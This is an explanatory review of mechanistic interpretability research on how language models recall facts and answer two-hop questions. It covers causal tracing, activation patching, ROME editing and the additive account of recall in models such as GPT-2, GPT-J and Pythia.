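# Parallel pathways for factual recall and multi-hop reasoning in language models

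## How a language model turns a factual question into an answer

A large language model is a neural network that computes what is likely to come next in a text. Training on huge amounts of text stores many facts in its numerical weights, so it can complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy" without consulting an outside source. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer how such networks get from the prompt to the answer. Their findings so far suggest several procedures. A model may retrieve facts about the Colosseum while it processes the name, then pick out the country. It may also raise the score of every country because the sentence calls for one. When a question joins two facts, the model may first work out the link between them, or it may go directly from the first name to the answer. Researchers disagree about how common each route is, how the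 routes combine, and which experiments could resolve these questions.

Two prompts are enough to explain most of this process. The first, "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", requires a single fact and comes from *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023). The second is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The answer, Austin, depends on Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. The Dallas question has since become a common test case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) used it on Gemma-3-4B-it.

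### From text to a score for every word

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer of the model revises in turn. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. The process can be pictured as a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. The vector in a column, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream at that position.

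The layers revise the vector by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the transformer, the network design behind these models, on this fact: the residual stream at any point is the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Write x₀ for the starting vector, aᵢ for what attention adds in layer i, and mᵢ for what the MLP adds there. Then

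xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

and at the top of Gemma's 34 layers

x₃₄ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₃₄ + m₃₄).

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs are also added together. A head assigns a weight to every position it can draw on, makes a transformed copy of the vector at each one, and adds the weighted sum of these copies to the stream at its own position. Separate weight matrices determine which positions a head draws on and what it copies, so two heads can copy different information from the same word. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at each position without access to the others and adds the result to the stream.

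Attention heads can use information from their own position and earlier ones, but not later ones, so word order makes the two prompts less similar than they seem. "Colosseum" comes before "country", so anything the model adds to the vector at the end of "Colosseum" can't depend on which fact is requested. In the Dallas prompt, "capital" and "state" come before "Dallas", so heads at the Dallas position can already use them.

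After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but only the scores at the last position, the final "of" or "is" in a question, determine the first token of the answer. Any information that affects that token therefore has to reach the last position by the final layer. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. A longer answer takes a new pass for every token, with the text so far appended to the prompt.

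### Why several components can push the same answer

The logit of "Italy" measures how well the final vector lines up with a fixed vector u, the row for "Italy" in the unembedding matrix. In symbols it is the dot product u · x₃₄. Since x₃₄ is a sum, the logit is one too:

logit(Italy) = u · x₀ + u · a₁ + u · m₁ + … + u · a₃₄ + u · m₃₄.

(The model rescales the final vector just before this step. Holding the scaling factor at its value for the prompt keeps the sum exact.)

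Every term is one component's contribution for or against "Italy", and no single contribution has to be decisive. In a made-up example, a head that draws on "Colosseum" adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and a head that draws on "country" adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Spain". Neither head needs information about what the other is doing. If these three words were the only candidates and all started at zero, the Colosseum head alone would leave "Italy" and "Rome" tied at 47% each. Both heads together give "Italy" a logit of 4 and the other two words 2 each, which raises the probability of "Italy" to 79%.

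However, the next layer may cancel part of what a layer adds. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of neighbouring layers over roughly 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such pattern. The equation above still holds, because a cancellation is another term in it. But a component with a large term may affect the output less than that term suggests, because the next layer may have cancelled part of it.

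### Questions that join two facts

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. A two-hop question like the Dallas one combines two triplets, (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3), here (Dallas, state, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin). The shared entity e2, Texas, is called the bridge entity. The prompt describes it as "the state containing Dallas" without naming it. If each relation is a function that returns one answer, the answer to the question is r2(r1(e1)). "The capital of Texas is" has the same answer but requires only one fact, so it is a one-hop prompt.

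A model can work through a two-hop question in writing, stating that Dallas is in Texas before it names the capital. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026) distinguishes this explicit reasoning from implicit reasoning, in which the model writes no intermediate step and all the work happens in its internal vectors. Latent composition is implicit reasoning that goes through the bridge entity. Unlike written reasoning, it must fit both lookups, in the right order, into a single pass through a fixed number of layers, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A shortcut avoids this constraint by going directly from e1 to e3, skipping e2. If "Dallas" and "Austin" appeared together often enough in the training text, the association between them might be enough for the model to answer.

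Models often know both facts and still fail to join them. Press and colleagues documented this "compositionality gap" in the GPT-3 models in 2022. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, take the examples on which a model gets both single hops right, and report the share of them on which it gets the combined question wrong:

compositionality gap = (both hops right, two-hop question wrong) ÷ (both hops right).

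*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested language models on 20 two-hop chains, each combining two single-hop questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered all 40 single-hop questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. With the combined questions reworded, it answered 14 correctly, and the gap shrank to 30 points. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B also answered only about half of the chains correctly. When these models failed, they typically gave the bridge entity, the answer to the first hop, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

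Larger models do better, up to a point. On four tasks, two of them factual, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter one, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. That difference is probably weak evidence about latent composition, because o4-mini is a reasoning model and could write out the bridge entity before answering.

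The gap is also hard to interpret. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that it mixes two failures. A model may recall both facts reliably but be unable to combine them, or it may have answered a single-hop question correctly once without being able to recall the fact reliably. A small gap is ambiguous too, because an answer reached by a shortcut counts as a success.

### Tools for looking inside

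The logit lens is the simplest way to read a vector from the middle of the network. Researchers apply the model's final step, the unembedding, to that vector to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. Zahedi and colleagues read the Dallas prompt in Gemma-3-4B-it with a newer variant, the Jacobian lens, which first accounts for the average effect of the later layers on a vector. At the last position, "Texas" ranked first at layer 25, followed by "Austin" in later layers. Researchers can also apply the unembedding to the output of a single head or MLP layer to get that component's term in the sum for the logit, a technique called direct logit attribution.

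*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to translate its internal vectors into text. The researcher takes a vector from one prompt and inserts it into another prompt designed to bring out its content. One such prompt is a list of words, each repeated after an arrow, with the vector in place of the last word. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector goes directly into the final layer. On four models, including LLaMA2 13B and Pythia 12B, the repetition prompt predicted the model's eventual next token better than the logit lens did from layer 10 upwards. The vector is the only information carried over from the original prompt, but the layers after the insertion can add knowledge of their own. If a vector for Dallas goes into "The capital of X is" and "Austin" comes out, the vector may have contained Austin, or the later layers may have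 retrieved it.

Both of these tools show what a vector contains. To learn what the model uses, researchers must intervene on its computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and the drop in the answer's logit measures how much the component mattered. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning inside the network, so the component's average output over many prompts is a slightly more principled replacement. A third option is its output on a different prompt.

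The difference between the two prompts determines what activation patching can find. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one value with the saved value from the same location. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that location carries information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats the test at the next location. With two prompts that differ only in "city" and "country", the researcher would instead find the locations that determine which attribute the model recalls.

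Zahedi and colleagues used the method to test Gemma-3-4B-it on questions about capitals. They took a prompt about Russia and replaced the vector at the country's name with the one from the same prompt about Japan. Up to layer 21, this changed the answer to Tokyo. From layer 22 on, the answer stayed Moscow because later positions had already received the relevant information from the name. Researchers disagree about how much such tests can prove about the route a model took.

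### Three meanings of "several routes"

The claim that a model reaches an answer by several routes can mean three different things. All three can be true at once, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Routes can be additive, meaning that several components each raise the logit of the right answer in a single forward pass and the output depends on the total. Chughtai and colleagues, who worked mainly on Pythia-2.8b, set three conditions: the contributions are independent, they differ in which other tokens they favour, and together they favour the right answer even where one alone would not. Lindsey and colleagues make this type of claim when they report that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexist on the Dallas prompt. If route A adds 3 points to an answer's logit and route B adds 2, ablating A leaves 2, provided that B does not change when A is removed.

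A route can also be a backup, which contributes little until another route fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed factual statements. In one example, they ablated the attention layer at layer 18, and the attention layer at layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than it had in the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70% of the loss, so ablating a route that supplied 3 points toward the answer would make it seem worth about 1. If either of two routes could produce the answer alone, ablating just one would change nothing, and a search that removes components one at a time would miss both.

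Finally, the route can depend on the prompt. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to two-hop questions that Llama 3 (3B) had answered correctly. When the task was to give the Spanish word for an English word's opposite, the English opposite appeared in the intermediate layers almost every time, but the director almost never appeared when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director. The lens can miss things, so this does not prove the model skipped the director. Across all the tasks they analysed, 82% of examples showed either a strong trace of the intermediate step or almost none.

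Averages hide this variety. If route A adds 5 points and route B adds none on half the prompts, and the reverse happens on the other half, each route averages 2.5 points. The averages would be the same if both routes added 2.5 points on every prompt, so only results for individual prompts can distinguish the two cases.

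## The view that facts are recalled in stages

The staged account divides factual recall into three steps. On the Colosseum prompt, the first step is subject enrichment, in which early MLP layers add facts about the building to the vector at the last token of its name. Next, in relation propagation, information from words such as "country" reaches the last position. Finally, in attribute extraction, attention heads in later layers use that information to read the country from the subject's vector and write it at the last position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) put the account in this form in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, and Popovič and Färber (2026) still describe a version of it as canonical in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*.

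Enrichment happens at the last token of the name because that is the first token that can draw on the whole name. When the relation comes after the name, as it does here, enrichment has to cover many facts, from which extraction then has to pick one.

### MLP layers as a memory

The idea that MLP layers hold facts goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). An MLP layer multiplies its input x by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function f to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The paper treats each row of the first matrix as a key k and the matching row of the second as a value v, so that

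MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + f(x · k₃) v₃ + …

When an input aligns closely with a key, the layer adds a large amount of the matching value to its output. The paper conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value raises the probability of the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. In older designs for neural memory, a softmax fixes the sum of the coefficients, so one can grow only if others shrink. MLP layers have no softmax, so many memories can contribute to the same vector at once.

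### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where such a memory acts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually destroys the answer.
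3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The indirect effect of the restored vector is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third. Restoration can normally recover at most the total effect, which is the drop in that probability from the first run to the second. In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowered the probability from 92.3% to 0.1%.

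Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points. Vectors at the last position in the final layers also had large effects, as expected. The new finding was the effect in the middle of the network, at a word the model had already passed. MLP outputs at that site had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

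In a further test, the researchers isolated the effect of the MLP layers by restoring a clean vector at the subject token while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one higher up worked almost as well as before, so the MLP layers in between had supplied something needed for the answer. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce this pattern.

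From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers recall a subject's properties at its last token, that the outputs of these layers accumulate, and that attention in high layers copies the sum to the last position in the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could hold any given fact. The claim about recall had direct support, but the claim about copying did not, because restoring a vector shows that it carries useful information but not how that information reaches the last position.

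### Cutting the connections

Geva and colleagues tested the transfer itself in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Their method, attention knockout, sets a head's score for a chosen position to minus infinity before the softmax, so the head gives that position a weight of zero. They stopped the last position from attending to either the subject's tokens or the other tokens of the prompt. They did this across several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J), since information blocked in one layer might otherwise get through in the next.

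Cutting off the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Cutting off the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore arrives before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first.

To find out what the subject's vector contains by then, Geva and colleagues took the 50 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list at layer 22 included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". They counted how many of the 50 tokens, leaving out common words, occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share, the attributes rate, climbed through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the name's starting vectors had a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. Zeroing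 early MLP outputs over ten consecutive layers reduced the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

The attributes rate is a loose measure of factual knowledge, because a word can be associated with a subject without expressing a fact about it. GPT-2's tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand".

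The evidence for extraction is more specific. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to what each attention layer of GPT-2 added at the last position, and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. The two matched in at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When the last position couldn't attend to the subject, the rate for attention layers fell to 30.2%. The heads also did more than copy the most prominent token in the subject's vector, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average. Extraction depended on enrichment too, since giving the attention layers an early version of the subject's vector lowered the extraction rate by up to half.

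They also found that in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head were enough to link one of the subject's tokens to the answer without enrichment. So attention heads store some facts as well as extract them. Almost a third of prompts showed no extraction by attention, so the three steps describe a common route in these models but probably not the only one.

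### Reading a fact with one matrix

If enrichment places facts in the subject's vector, a simple rule might be enough to read them out. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such rules in GPT-J, using 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. For each relation, they replaced everything the model does between the subject's vector s and the final vector o with

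o ≈ β W s + b.

The matrix W records how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight example facts. The vector b is an average offset, and the constant β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

For 48% of the relations, this rule gave the same next token as the full model for most subjects. It did much worse on the subject's vector before any layer had processed it, which is good evidence that enrichment contributes to recall. The researchers also used the rule in reverse to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that GPT-J would name his instrument as the guitar instead of the trumpet. Such changes tended to succeed more often for relations with more accurate rules, with a correlation of 0.84.

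Linear rules worked poorly for other relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear rule matched it on more than 6% of them. Linear rules did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the range of such answers may be too large to encode linearly at a single layer, so the model may need several layers to decode them. Even when the subject's vector contains the fact, extracting it can be more complicated than a lookup with one matrix.

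The same rules could find facts that the model failed to give. Hernandez and colleagues built 11,891 prompts to mislead GPT-J by repeating a falsehood, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo before asking for the capital. The model's top token was the true answer in 2% of cases. The linear rule, applied to the vector at the subject's last mention, ranked the true answer first in 54%. Enrichment had often taken place even though a different route, copying from the prompt, determined the output.

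### A lookup at the last position

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, instead place the decisive lookup at the last position. In their account, attention heads bring the subject's name there, and a later MLP layer converts it into the answer. For a question about a country's capital, they compare this to a function, get_capital(X), with the country as its argument.

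Their main experiment used the 12-layer GPT-2 small and 225 prompts of the form "As we all know, the capital of X is". In the logit lens at the last position, the country's name emerged at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Patching singled out one head in each of these layers. Both heads drew mostly on the country's name, and the more weight they gave it, the more strongly their output favoured that name as the next token (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). The general pattern also appeared in larger models, up to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

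Lv and colleagues also asked how the heads' contribution stands out from everything else in the residual stream. They approximated each MLP output as a weighted sum of the outputs of the heads in its layer, the incoming vector, and a remainder. In layer 9, the head that carried the country had the highest weight, +0.08. Most of the others had negative weights, down to −0.64, so the MLP partly cancelled them. In the deep layers, the remainder pushed the vector towards the capital.

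Like the account from Geva and colleagues, this one involves attention heads that move information from the subject and MLP layers that supply facts. The two accounts differ on whether the MLP layers supply most of the facts before or after the move. The layer 9 head makes this difference smaller, because it could map some countries to their capitals with its own weights and so did part of the lookup while it passed the name along.

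### Whether edits reveal where a fact is

Meng and colleagues also tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix W of a single MLP layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first computed a key k\* by averaging the layer's internal vector at the end of the name over many short contexts. They then searched for an output v\* that would make the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

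Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, and the use of C keeps the disturbance to other memories small. On a benchmark of 10,000 statements, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. It was natural to conclude that tracing had found the right place.

Hase and colleagues showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and, for each fact and layer, compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. They then tested other editing methods and tasks that seemed closer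 to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In all of these tests, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But this high success rate is also a problem for Meng and colleagues, because if edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little, a successful edit can't confirm that the fact was there. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) strengthened the point by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could work as well as adjusting the whole model.

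This objection weakens the use of edits as evidence for the staged account more than it weakens the account itself. Hase and colleagues themselves say that tracing shows which vectors carry a fact during a forward pass, which is a different question from where to edit. They add that tracing correctly identified the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues more directly that some ways of locating facts do help with editing. Methods that choose components by their effect on the output tend to find the ones that extract a fact. Editing those components can leave the fact in the model, and a differently worded prompt or a little retraining may bring it back. Edits to the components that look the fact up were more robust. This result indirectly supports the staged account because it depends on enrichment and extraction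 being separate steps.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer a more recent explanation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They suggest that a subject's vector must go through several transformations before the model can use the fact, and that an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, wherever the fact may be.

### Which stages held up in newer models

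Later tests have supported subject enrichment. Hochman and colleagues tested it on 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They copied the subject's vector from one layer into all later layers, so the model couldn't add to it, and looked for the earliest layer at which the answer stayed correct. On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. Replacing the vector after that point with one for a different subject made the answer wrong in more than 99% of cases.

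Enrichment also turned out to take more than a single lookup. Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest chain of layers that could still produce the answer when the other layers received vectors for a different subject (Bill Gates, say, in a question about Angela Merkel's mother tongue). The chains averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the starting vector, and often skipped layers. About 80% of facts had a second chain that finished much deeper in the network, although it's unclear whether the models ever use these alternatives in an ordinary run. The finished vector wasn't always enough either. When only the later layers received it and the earlier ones carried another subject, the answer was wrong in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen, evidently because other positions needed information from the subject before enrichment was complete.

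The claim that MLP layers do most of the enrichment is less secure. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing across 17 models. Early MLP layers dominated in most GPT and Llama models, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen 2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers at the subject's last token also had large effects. But when Choe and colleagues held the most influential layers at their corrupted values, the MLP layers mattered far more in every model:

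| Model | Fall in tracing effect, attention held | Fall in tracing effect, MLP held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

A third test, which set outputs to zero over five consecutive layers, again showed a large role for early attention in the Qwen models, and also in Llama 3.2 3B. Choe and colleagues trust this test more because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer, and they conclude that Qwen models keep many facts in attention. A simpler possible explanation is that a name often spans several tokens, which early attention must combine before an MLP layer can recognise the name. Removing that attention would then prevent enrichment even if the MLP layers held every fact. Choe and colleagues leave the cause of the difference open.

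The newer evidence for relation propagation comes mainly from decoding. Popovič and Färber trained linear classifiers to tell five relations apart from the outputs of attention heads just before the answer. Accuracy was about 90% in three Llama 3 models and Qwen3 4B, compared with 20% for guessing. It fell to about 65% when the classifiers used only the information that the heads had copied from the subject's last token. So information about the relation reaches the final position, and much of it comes from words other than the subject. The classifiers can't show that the models use this information to choose the answer.

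The account of extraction has changed the most. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the last position of questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" in Qwen 2.5 3B. They subtracted the vector for the same question about China and removed the part of the difference that distinguished the continents. The remaining direction indicated which country the question was about. Reversing the vector along this direction changed both the answer and the information about the continent in later layers, while that information was still forming. If heads copied a finished attribute from the subject's position, altering the country at the last position should have had little effect. The result fits more easily with the account from Lv and colleagues, in which the name arrives first and later layers look up the answer.

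The order of these steps also varied between models. In a related test with two countries in the prompt, Wei and colleagues found that the signal selecting the country and the content of the answer partly overlapped in Gemma's middle layers. In Llama, they found no sustained range of layers in which changing that signal had a clear effect. Popovič and Färber describe retrieval in current models as spread over the subject, the relation and the last position, with contributions that add up. Chughtai and colleagues had described their subject, relation and mixed heads in the same way.

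## The view that recall is a sum of independent contributions

The subject's vector holds many facts by the time later layers read it, so the staged account must explain how the model selects one. Geva and colleagues suggested that information about the relation guides late attention heads to the requested attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found that much of this selection can happen without such guidance. In their account, some components raise the scores of many words associated with the Colosseum, others raise the scores of many countries, and "Italy" scores highest because both sets of components raise its score. They call this the additive motif.

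### Three conditions

Every logit in a transformer is a sum, so the view that recall is additive needs a stricter definition. Chughtai and colleagues set three conditions: the contributions are independent, they differ clearly in which other tokens they raise, and they reinforce each other on the right answer. Each contribution must also be direct and must raise the right answer's logit relative to the average logit in the vocabulary.

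Their example is a model that has to tell whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6, which would not be additive. Or one circuit could add 1 to the logit of "true" for every multiple of 2, a separate circuit could add 1 for every multiple of 3, and "false" could get a constant 1.5. "True" would then score 2 for 12, which is above 1.5, but only 1 for 8 or 9. The model would get the right answer even though neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6. Two circuits that each tested for divisibility by 6 would not count as additive, since the second would only make the model more confident.

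The Colosseum prompt can work in the same way, even if each part of the prompt alone favours a wrong answer. Suppose that the subject and the relation contribute these amounts (the numbers are invented):

| Contribution from | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colosseum" | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| "country" | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

If these were the only candidates, the subject's contribution alone would make "Rome" the most likely answer, with a probability of 60%, and the relation's alone would make "Spain" the most likely, with 59%. Added together, the two contributions would give "Italy" a probability of 74%.

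Chughtai and colleagues speculate that training produces such a scheme because several shallow circuits need fewer consecutive steps than one circuit that works out the exact answer. They also suggest that small errors matter little, because the softmax gives a very low probability to a word that trails the top word by a few points. They did not test either explanation.

### Splitting a logit by head and by word

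The main evidence comes from direct logit attribution. Chughtai and colleagues calculated each attention head's direct contribution to a logit, then split that contribution among the words it came from.

This works because a head's output is itself a weighted sum over positions. Write zₖ for the vector at token k as it enters the layer (after rescaling), αₖ for the weight the head gives that token, and W for the matrix that determines what the head copies. With u again standing for the unembedding vector of "Italy", the head's contribution at the last position is

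u · (α₁Wz₁ + α₂Wz₂ + … + αₜWzₜ) = α₁(u · Wz₁) + α₂(u · Wz₂) + … + αₜ(u · Wzₜ).

Each term on the right is the contribution of one token through one head. Adding up the terms for the subject's tokens, and separately those for the relation's tokens, gives two numbers per head. For each relation, the researchers averaged both numbers over all prompts and took the ratio

contribution from the subject's tokens ÷ contribution from the relation's tokens.

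They call a head a subject head if the ratio is above 10, a relation head if it is below 1/10, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Head 8 in layer 26 of Pythia-2.8b, for example, counts as mixed but behaves like a subject head on some prompts. On the Colosseum prompt, it adds 0.96 to "Italy" from the subject and 0.11 from the relation, a ratio of about 9. On the same question about the Eiffel Tower, its ratio for "France" is about 21.

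### Four mechanisms

Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering 10 relations such as a landmark's country, an athlete's sport and a food's main nutrient. They also listed other facts about each subject and other possible answers for each relation. They found four mechanisms, all acting at the last position.

Subject heads read facts from the enriched vector at the end of the name. To find out what a head extracts, the researchers applied its copying matrix directly to that vector, and then the unembedding. One head gave "USA" and "Chicago" for Michael Jordan, "London" and "England" for David Beckham, and "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum. These heads also extract facts that aren't needed to complete the prompt. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still substantially raises the logit for "basketball".

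Relation heads, by contrast, draw on words such as "sport" or "country" and raise the scores of many possible answers, without favouring the right one. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the most important relation head ranked "soccer" 6th, "tennis" 9th and "basketball" 31st. The researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes. On average the model did no worse, so these outputs carried little information specific to the athlete. The same swap between prompts about different landmarks slightly reduced the right country's lead over the other landmark's country.

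Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation in the prompt. One of them contributed most to "basketball" when it attended to "Michael Jordan" and most to "games" when it attended to the relation.

The MLP layers at the last position also raise answers of the right type. For the Eiffel Tower's country, their summed output ranked "Niger" first and the first token of "Burkina Faso" second, while "France" was not in the top 50.

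The model's final scores show traces of both lists. On the Colosseum prompt, the three highest-scoring tokens were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome". Albania is a country with no link to the building, and Rome is linked to the building but is not a country.

All four mechanisms contributed a substantial share of the right answer's logit: 18% for subject heads, 24% for relation heads, 27% for mixed heads and 30% for MLPs. These figures leave out several components that pushed against the answer. The researchers also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits while leaving its effect on other components intact, so that later layers could not compensate. They measured the increase in the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer:

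| Relation | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport of an athlete | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Country of a landmark | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Capital of a country | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Main nutrient of a food | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

For landmarks, removing the relation heads did the most damage, although these heads barely distinguish Italy from Spain. The loss rose by 710%, which is equivalent to the typical probability of the right answer falling from about 60% to under 2%. Presumably words such as "Rome" could then compete with the right answer. For nutrients, removing the relation heads had little effect, so the balance between the mechanisms depends heavily on the relation.

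### What a narrow measure leaves out

Chughtai and colleagues argue that earlier work missed some of these mechanisms because of what it measured. Their example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The model has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. The paper measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the paper explained how the model chooses between the names but not why it produces a name at all.

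The invented logits above show how misleading this can be. Measured by the lead of "Italy" over "Spain", the subject contributes 2.5 points and the relation −0.5, so the relation seems to do slight harm. Measured by the lead over "Rome", the relation contributes 2 points and the subject −0.5. Each measure misses half of the computation. Chughtai and colleagues accept narrow measures, since it is legitimate to ask which name the model picks, but they ask researchers to be explicit about which part of the behaviour remains unexplained.

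### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence comes from a small set of prompts and mainly from one model, Pythia-2.8b, which is now more than three years old. The researchers briefly checked GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models on two relations and found the same types of attention head. They kept a prompt if the right answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, although it usually ranked first. They mostly chose facts with short, common answers, such as sports and countries. Few of the answers are names of people or companies, on which the linear rules of Hernandez and colleagues did worst.

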